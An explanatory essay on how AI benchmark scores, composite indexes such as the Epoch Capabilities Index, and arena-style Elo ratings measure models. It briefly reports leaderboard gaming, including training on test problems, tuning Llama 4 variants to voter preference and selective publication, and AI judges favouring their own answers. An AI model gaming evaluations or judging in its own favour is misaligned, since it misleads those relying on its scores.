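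The order of the models, by contrast, was the same on the new test set and largely stable on several other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong. A change of mix can reverse the order, as with models A and B, but this rarely happened with the ImageNet models, presumably because the better ones were better on most kinds of image.

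For language models, even the thing to be measured is often unclear. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched 46,114 articles for keywords, used a language model to screen the 2,189 that matched, and had 29 experts check and annotate the rest. They found that:

- 78.2% of the articles define what the benchmark is supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested.
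- 53.4% give evidence that the benchmark measures it.
- 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and when two reviewers annotated the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

The way a benchmark's items are chosen also matters. More than a quarter of the benchmarks include at least some items drawn from whatever data was easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A percentage on such a benchmark may be a precise estimate of performance on a population of tasks that nobody would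 have chosen deliberately.

A score can also depend on skills the test isn't meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a test that asks models to solve a simple logic puzzle and present the answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is.

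One way to find out what a benchmark measures is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those from a test of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 for the main analysis. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks of the same kind. The way benchmarks collect and mark answers was also a better predictor of which ones would agree than the concept they were supposed to measure.

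Some benchmarks may not measure what they are supposed to measure. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives results closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

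The BBQ result is more convincing than the result about reasoning and knowledge. Two abilities can be distinct and still rise together across models, because training larger models on more data tends to improve both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this kind of general factor. Their results do show that we usually can't tell from a percentage on a "reasoning" benchmark whether a model is better at reasoning in particular.

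### When the test itself changes

A score can also change because somebody revised the test, which happens often with composite indexes. In June 2026, for example, version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), upgraded three of its benchmarks, removed one and changed the weights. Version 4.2, released in September, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it, added two new benchmarks and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions. Version 4.3 followed within days, with a harder test of command-line work and a new test of automating office tasks.

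OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, while Artificial Analysis put it at 53 on version 4.3. Only the index had changed, so plotting both numbers on one chart would give the false impression that the model had sharply declined. Removing a benchmark on which a model does very well and adding harder ones lowers its score, just as models A and B lost points when the share of hard items rose.

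Revisions can also change the gaps between models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays an early assessment that Astra performed about as well on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scores Astra 6 points higher than Sol. The new tasks are the most likely reason, although the company had also improved its grading. The measured gap between Astra and Sol therefore depends on which tasks the index includes and how it weights them.

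Artificial Analysis has good reason to make these changes, since an index made of tests that every leading model passes would no longer distinguish between those models. But scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable unless someone runs the same models on both.

Other revisions correct mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model gets credit for a problem if its fix passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had checks that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the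 model be independent of the test.

Bad checks make models look worse than they are, while exposure during training makes them look better. There is no reason to expect these two faults to cancel out or to affect all models equally. The percentage measures how often the model passes the automatic checks, which is not quite how often it solves the problems.

Mistakes are also common in very difficult benchmarks, where few people can check the answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The update addressed errors in 42% of all problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The 98% that OpenAI reported for Astra on that tier therefore comes from a different test than earlier models' scores on the original 50 problems. Most of the improvement over those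 scores surely comes from better models, but the difference between the old and new percentages also includes the effect of the corrections.

### Averaging over all possible tasks

Giving equal weight to every possible task would not remove the need for somebody to choose the tasks. There are infinitely many possible tasks, so equal weights could not add up to 100%. Equal weighting also fails for finite sets, because for any test made of yes-or-no questions, there is a possible test with the same questions and the opposite answer key. A model that gets 90% on one gets 10% on the other, and every model averages 50% over the two.

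Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a different weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They consider an agent, which is anything that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards, and they define its intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep the total reward within a fixed limit. *V* is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every environment in *E* gets some weight, and simpler ones get more. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million.

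Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, a universal computer whose language fixes the lengths. Suppose policy P earns a reward of 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, while policy Q earns 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y. If X takes 10 bits and Y takes 20 on the reference machine, X counts about a thousand times as much as Y. P then scores higher than Q on these two environments, but Q would score higher on a machine that reversed the lengths.

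A program for one machine also runs on another if we add a translator, so the program lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. But even with a translator of only 100 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy a computer can carry out, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close as we like to the best score available on that machine. They chose a machine whose shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever after. Even a policy of always taking the same action is nearly optimal on a machine chosen this way.

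A defender of the measure can reply that such a machine is contrived and that we should use a simple, ordinary one. This is a sensible way to avoid absurd results, but there are many simple machines and no agreed way to choose one as the neutral standard. Once someone chooses a machine, every duplicate of an agent has the same universal intelligence, but that choice also determines the mix of tasks.

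## Ability scores estimated across many benchmarks

Every percentage score depends on the choice of tasks. Item response theory (IRT) is an attempt to remove that dependence by estimating a test-taker's ability separately from the items' difficulty. If an IRT model fits the results, an examiner can compare two students who took different tests. AI evaluators need something similar to compare models from different years, because a benchmark that challenges the best models of 2026 would have been far too hard for those of 2022, and one that suited the older models is now too easy.

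### How difficulty cancels out

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Truong and Koyejo write the chance of a right answer as

$$P = \sigma(\theta - \beta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

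It helps to work with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance means odds of 3, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the S-curve and leaves only the gap, θ − β. Suppose two students, Vera and Leo, face the same item. Subtracting Leo's log-odds from Vera's gives

$$(\theta_V - \beta) - (\theta_L - \beta) = \theta_V - \theta_L$$

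Item difficulty cancels out when one test-taker's odds of success are divided by another's. For example, suppose Vera has a 90% chance on an easy item and Leo has 75%, while on a harder item she has 50% and he has 25%. She leads by 15 percentage points on the first item and by 25 on the second. But her odds are 9 to 1 on the first item and his are 3 to 1, while on the second hers are 1 to 1 and his are 1 to 3. Her odds are therefore three times his on both items, as they would be on any other item.

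Rasch called this property specific objectivity, meaning that the comparison of two test-takers does not depend on which items they answered. By the same cancellation, the comparison of two items does not depend on who answered them. Once an examiner knows the difficulties of a large set of items, any selection from it should therefore give the same estimate of Vera's ability, apart from random error. Truong and Koyejo compare this to mercury and alcohol thermometers that give the same temperature.

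The Rasch model also justifies scoring by the number of correct answers. If it holds, that number contains all the information that the results provide about ability. Two AI models that each solve 600 of the same 1,000 problems therefore get the same ability estimate, even if they solved quite different problems.

This holds only if the results follow the pattern that the Rasch model assumes, and they may not. In the earlier discussion of task mixes, model A solved 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B solved 70% and 50%. A's odds of success are almost four times B's on the easy items but less than half of B's on the hard ones. No pair of abilities in a Rasch model produces this pattern, so fitting one to these results would hide how much the comparison depends on the items.

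### Items with different slopes

Items can also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a slope, *a*, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

$$P = \sigma\big(a\,(\theta - \beta)\big)$$

Subtracting Leo's log-odds from Vera's now gives *a*(θ_V − θ_L). The difficulty still cancels, but the slope remains, so how far ahead Vera is depends on the item again. If her odds are three times Leo's on an item with a slope of 1, they are nine times his on an item with a slope of 2, and about 1.7 times his on an item with a slope of ½.

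Some of the objectivity remains. If all the slopes are positive, Vera is ahead of Leo on every item. The ratio between two gaps is also the same on every item. Suppose a third student, Kim, is weaker than both, and Vera's lead over Leo in log-odds is twice Leo's lead over Kim on one item. It is then twice as large on every other item, because the slope cancels when we divide one gap by the other. But the total number of right answers is no longer enough to estimate ability, because success on a steep item counts for more than success on a shallow one.

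Psychometricians disagree about whether to keep items with unequal slopes. According to Truong and Koyejo, Rasch's followers hold that such items do not measure a single thing in the same way, so examiners should discard the ones that do not fit. Their opponents reply that a statistical model should describe the data and that discarding items wastes information.

The more flexible model fits AI results better, at least as a description. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, where a "right" answer might be a refusal to help with a crime. The slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight.

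Some of the steepest slopes are probably noise, since there were thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting the models into two halves, finding the 25 steepest items in one half, and estimating the slopes of those items again from the other half. On the AdvBench benchmark, the second estimates were only 28% as large as the first. With a method that discourages extreme estimates, they were 68% as large.

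IRT also removes only some of the influences from outside the model. Comparing two models cancels out item difficulty, which is the same for both, but not the effect of a prompt that suits one model better than the other. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined results on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU from two public leaderboards with different testing procedures, and the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. They therefore define ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and testing procedure.

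### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter equation to whole benchmarks and gives each AI model one number. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collaborated on the work, and Google DeepMind paid for it.

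Any one benchmark distinguishes only some models, and the index addresses this problem. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. They add that o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

Models of intermediate ability can link such benchmarks. Suppose an old model gets 25% on an easy benchmark, a newer model gets 75% on it and 25% on a hard benchmark, and the newest gets 75% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have the same slope, the odds of a correct answer rise ninefold from each model to the next, so the newest model's odds would be 81 times the oldest's on either benchmark. The oldest model, untested on the hard benchmark, would get about 4% on it.

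The assumption about slopes is essential. If the hard benchmark were twice as steep as the easy one, the same scores would imply that the second step was half as large as the first. The relative slopes can be measured only if at least two models have informative scores on both benchmarks.

The equation for the index is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[C - D]\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This looks like the equation for a single exam question, but the result is now an average over a whole benchmark rather than a right or wrong answer. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies within a benchmark. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them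 to passing nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability, and the slope is steep.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Benchmark | Slope | Score expected at ECI 140 | At 145 | At 150 | ECI points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | about 13 |

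### Fitting everything at once

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together from the scores. The estimates depend on each other, because a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. They can still have a definite solution, just as the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations can.

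The original fit estimated one capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks, for a total of 255 unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. They used least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty that discouraged extreme values.

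Epoch AI has since replaced this with a Bayesian version, which produces thousands of sets of values that are all plausible given the scores, rather than one best set. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and the 90% interval around it leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The calculation starts by treating all capability values within a wide range as equally likely. It ignores release dates, developers and computing power, so the scores alone determine whether newer models get higher ECIs.

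The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores vary most when the expected score is near 50%, and less as it approaches 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores are typically off by 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, they would be off by about 6 points at 90% and about 2 points at 99%.

A model needs at least four normalized scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The index also includes a qualifying model's other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives an earlier rule, which required only four benchmark results of any kind.

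The stricter rule makes sense because scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of how far a model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, one extra percentage point in the middle of the curve corresponds to about a fifth of an ECI point, while going from 99% to 99.9% corresponds to about 11 ECI points. If all of a model's scores are near-perfect, its ability could be almost any distance above the difficulty of the benchmarks it took.

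### Shifting and stretching the scale

Even perfect data would not determine the numbers on the scale, because the equation uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. So does multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing every slope by that number.

One is a shift. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, GPT-5 goes from 150 to 250 and ARC-AGI from 145.4 to 245.4, but the gap is still 4.6 and the expected score is still 72%.

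The other is a stretch. If we divide every capability and difficulty by 20, all the gaps become 20 times smaller, but we can multiply every slope by 20 to compensate. Suppose we do both, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from 130 to 0 and GPT-5 moves from 150 to 1:

| Scale | GPT-5's capability | ARC-AGI's difficulty | ARC-AGI's slope | Slope × gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 145.4 | 0.21 | 0.966 | 72% |
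| New scale | 1 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.966 | 72% |

No benchmark result could be evidence for one row over the other. Takayama and Shimizu state the general rule that an analyst using a two-parameter model has to add two constraints to fix the origin and the unit, and that these constraints do not change any predicted response.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If we stretch and shift that scale so that these two models score 130 and 150, GPT-4's score changes from 1.60 to 125. A later edition of the ECI has GPT-4 at 125.8. Scores of 1.60 and 125.8 can therefore represent nearly the same result, and the small remaining difference comes from the data and the fitting.

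The models' relative positions are the same however the scale is set. In the September 2026 edition of the index, for example, o1 is about 63% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, whatever scores those two models are assigned.

### Why two models have no error bars

The index shows no intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 because they anchor its scale, not because Epoch AI knows their capabilities perfectly.

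During the fitting, Epoch AI uses a temporary scale on which the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Every model, including the two anchors, has an uncertain position on it. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts each plausible set of values separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Suppose that one set puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, o1 at 2.2 and GPT-5 at 3.0 on the temporary scale. Then o1 is 60% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so its ECI is 142. Another set puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.4, o1 at 2.4 and GPT-5 at 3.0. In that set o1 is 62.5% of the way up, so its ECI is 142.5. The two sets give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different values on the temporary scale, but its ECI is exactly 130 in both, and the difference shows up in o1's ECI instead.

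So each of the other intervals describes a position relative to the anchors. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, two models have a value of exactly 130.00. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval, while a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash has an interval from 118.6 to 132.2. This difference does not show that one model is easier to measure than the other, because the Gemini model would have no interval if Epoch AI had chosen it as the anchor instead.

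Models far from both anchors also tend to have wider intervals. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.1's interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8, while that of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, runs from 85.6 to 103.4. One reason is that an error in the distance between the anchors has a larger effect on scores further from them. LLaMA-7B is 34 points below the lower anchor, so a 5% error in the distance between the anchors would move its score by more than 1.5 points, but would hardly move the score of a model close to GPT-5.

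### Why values change between editions

Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI can shift even if nobody has tested that model again, because new results change the joint fit. The edition with models up to December 2025 can be compared with the one that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 84.9 | 90.7 | +5.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
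| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

At least one pair of models also switched order. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one, but their intervals overlap too much for either order to be meaningful.

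Such changes can come from a new convention, better estimation, or a different mix of benchmarks. Only a different mix is a reason to think the index now measures something else.

A change of convention is the most harmless of these, and one may already have happened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, published when the index launched, named GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort as the upper anchor, but the table of models up to December 2025 gives the 150 to GPT-5 at high effort. If GPT-5 at high effort would have scored 151 on the old scale, moving the 150 to it would multiply every distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20/21, and a model at 160 would drop to about 158.6. The models' positions relative to one another would stay the same.

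But if both editions use the same two anchors, a change in the scale's convention cannot explain the changes in the table, because fixing two points leaves no way to shift or stretch the scale. The extra 0.4 points for o1 must then have another cause.

Better estimation could easily account for it. In the earlier edition, o1's interval ran from 139.9 to 143.8, so a change of 0.4 is well within the uncertainty Epoch AI had already reported. The scores for Phi-1.5 and LLaMA-7B changed more, but their earlier intervals were also much wider. LLaMA-7B's ran from 65.6 to 100.6.

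A model's ECI can change even when the new information is about a different model. In the earlier example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-5 are at 1.0, 2.2 and 3.0 on the temporary scale. If further tests lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.9, o1 is 63% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 instead of 60%, and its ECI rises from 142 to 142.6. GPT-5's ECI stays at 150 because Epoch AI defines it as 150.

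Changing the mix of benchmarks is a more serious problem because models have different strengths. Adding benchmarks would only make the estimates more precise if they all measured the same single ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

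Suppose one model performs like a 150 on programming and a 140 on images, and another performs like a 142 on programming and a 148 on images. With one equally informative benchmark of each kind, both would score about 145. If Epoch AI added a second programming benchmark with the same results, the first model would rise to about 147 and the second would fall to 144. The scores would change without any new information about how well either model programs or handles images, because the index would now measure something closer to programming ability. A percentage score changes in much the same way when the share of easy items goes up.

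The mix can change even if no questions are added. If one benchmark were split into two halves of similar difficulty, the original method would count them as two benchmarks and give those questions roughly twice the weight. Ho and colleagues raise this problem, which arises because their method uses each benchmark's average score instead of the results on individual questions. They used averages because question-by-question results are not available for many benchmarks.

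Several small models from 2023 rose together by 4 to 6 points, which suggests a common cause. The two editions alone do not show whether that cause was new benchmarks, revised slopes for the old ones, or a change in the fitting method. Epoch AI's code is public, so somebody could check by running the current method on the old data and then adding the new benchmarks one at a time. If the models that rose were consistently the ones that do well on what the new benchmarks test, the change in the mix of benchmarks would be the likely explanation.

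The Bayesian calculation behind the published intervals treats the list of benchmarks as fixed and assumes that one number per model is enough. The intervals therefore cover uncertainty about a model's position on this index, but not how much that position would change if the index used another reasonable list.

### What Epoch AI claims for the index

Epoch AI says that ECI values are meaningful only for comparing models. It also says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed S-curve and does not follow from the choice of anchors.

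An ECI value can also be compared with a benchmark. An ECI of 150, together with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, predicts a score of 72%. This prediction is about a single model, and if it is correct, it is also correct for every copy of that model under the same conditions.

The accuracy of such predictions varies by benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones and found an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, where 1 would be a perfect fit. These figures are respectable for a method that describes each model with one number, but they do not show that one number is enough. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reworking of the index, uses four numbers for each model.

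Ho and colleagues acknowledge that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number", and say they chose this simple version of their method to see whether it would work at all. They also find it unclear what a capability of 3 on their scale would mean. They suggest interpreting scores by comparison with familiar models, so that o1-mini, for example, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. But they admit that people's impressions of such jumps are vague and may depend on things the method leaves out, like speed and price.

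Problems with the benchmarks and their scores also affect the index. The selection of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and many of the scores come from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model. Epoch AI adds that developers may report only their best results or train their models to do well on particular tests. It tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

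Errors in answer keys can lower the estimated ability of the strongest models in particular. If a tenth of the accepted answers on a benchmark like ARC-AGI were wrong, a model that solved everything correctly would score about 90%. Under the equation, that score would correspond to an ECI of about 156, even if the model's other results implied 170.

When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores are on the flat part of the S-curve and give little information about where its middle is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, and those estimates will remain uncertain until some models start to do well on them.

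## Ratings from head-to-head contests

A benchmark needs a rule for marking answers, and no such rule exists for much of what people ask chatbots to do. Nobody can mark a condolence letter right or wrong, for example, but most people can pick the better of two. Evaluators can collect many of these choices and convert them into a single rating for each model, using the mathematics that chess federations use to rate players. Each model is then measured against rival models instead of benchmark items.

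### How the odds multiply

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A's odds of winning are therefore π_A/π_B. Suppose A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit both results and predict that A will beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter.

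Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, so that ratios become differences:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a rating gap of 120 points, 3 to 1 to a gap of 191, and 6 to 1 to a gap of 311. A, B and C could therefore be rated 1,311, 1,191 and 1,000, and adding 500 to all three ratings would not change any prediction. The equation relating odds to rating gaps is the Rasch equation with an opponent in place of the item.

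Elo's own procedure adjusts both players' ratings after every game:

$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + K \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and K sets how much a rating can change after each game. Because A's expected result against B was two-thirds, with K at 32 it gains about 11 points for winning and drops about 21 for losing. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Fitting the Bradley–Terry equation to all the results at once avoids this.

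### How the rest of the pool can change a gap

If the odds multiply in this way for every opponent, the gap between two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool. Adding a strong model may move A from first place to second, but A still beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and refitting the ratings still puts them about 120 points apart. A and B would have the same gap in any other pool, as long as the contests are of the same kind.

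But the odds may not multiply. Suppose three models answer equal numbers of coding questions, letters and translations, and the better answer always wins:

| Type of prompt | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on coding and translation, B beats C on coding and letters, and C beats A on letters and translation. If each model has a single rating, A cannot rank above B, B above C and C above A all at once. If every pair meets equally often on each task, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same rating. It therefore predicts an even match for every pair, although one model in each pair wins two-thirds of the contests.

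Now suppose C's developer enters a near-copy of C, which ties with C and does just as well as C against the others. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, while A has two that usually beat it. Refitting the ratings puts B 58 points above A, which predicts that B will win about 58% of their contests. But neither model has changed, and A still beats B two times in three. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deviation Ratings* that near-copies can distort the ratings of competitors that counter or complement them, and propose a rating that copies cannot shift.

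An uneven schedule can have a similar effect. If A and B meet nine times as often as either meets C, the fit puts A 50 points above C and B 50 points below C. If B and C meet most often instead, B comes first.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that uneven schedules can produce a wrong order even without cycles. Suppose players have a consistent ranking, where the better of any two does at least as well against every opponent. Given enough games, the ratings recover that ranking if all pairs are equally likely to meet, but they may not under an arbitrary schedule.

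Tang and colleagues also tested how well the equation describes real contests, using eight datasets that included chess, tennis and 1.49 million contests between 129 language models. They added extra terms to the equation. If the equation were right, these terms would improve its fit only by chance, but in all eight datasets they improved it by more than chance could explain.

With so many contests, though, even a small departure from the equation is detectable. On the language-model data, Elo's average prediction error was 0.6607, compared with 0.693 for always guessing 50%. A method that tracked a separate win rate for each pair, and could therefore represent cycles, did slightly worse at 0.6619. Having to learn 8,256 win rates put it at a disadvantage, but the result still suggests that strong cycles were rare.

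### Voters and prompts

Those language-model contests came from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also chooses which models to pair.

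"A beats B" is therefore short for "these voters preferred A's answers to B's on these prompts". With a fixed panel of voters and a fixed list of prompts, every copy of A would have the same odds against every copy of B. On a public website, the voters and prompts keep changing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model with unusually good Russian would have gained from this shift without any change to its weights.

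*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards also rose over time, while many of the models they judged stayed the same. Ratings may not show this change. If voters became stricter towards all models alike, they might click "both are bad" more often, but no model would gain on any other.

Voters also respond to presentation. The ranking changed when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted for answer length and formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and Li extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. They caution that the data are observational, so cheerful answers might win partly because they are also better.

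The adjusted rating isn't obviously truer than the unadjusted one. Every copy of a wordy model is wordy, so if readers like long answers, the unadjusted rating correctly describes how those copies would fare with those readers. The adjusted rating estimates how the model would fare if its answers looked like other models' answers, which is more useful to someone who cares mainly about content.

Developers can also tune a model to please the voters. Willison quotes the operators' April 2025 statement that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the released version as a separate entry. The first rating may have been accurate, but it was for a different model from the one Meta had released.

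A language model can replace the voters. Evaluators can keep such a judge fixed and copy it, which they can't do with the public, but it has biases. According to the literature reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), AI judges are sensitive to the answers' order and length, and to whether the judge wrote one of them. Their preferences also often run in cycles, especially when the judge is a weak model, so a cycle in the results may come from the judge rather than the contestants.

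Ranking models by contests against many opponents seems to work slightly better than comparing them all with a single baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ran a round-robin among 20 models with an AI judge. After an adjustment for length, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline.

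Repeated prompts can move a rating as much as repeated opponents can. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first, perhaps partly because it was judging its own answers. Its Elo rank fell sharply after the researchers added 250 redundant copies of prompts on which it did badly.

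Their alternative treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts and two others pick models. Copies of a prompt share the weight of the original, and Gemini stayed first on this rating even with 500 copies. Sharing the weight protects a leaderboard from someone who floods it with one question. But if thousands of people sincerely ask the same thing, a rating that ignores the repetition no longer describes how satisfied the average user would be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that discounting repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory.

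### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena using records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Their best-known finding is that some providers could privately test many unnamed variants of a model, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The paper's later conference abstract, which doesn't name the provider, adds that the one published model took second place.

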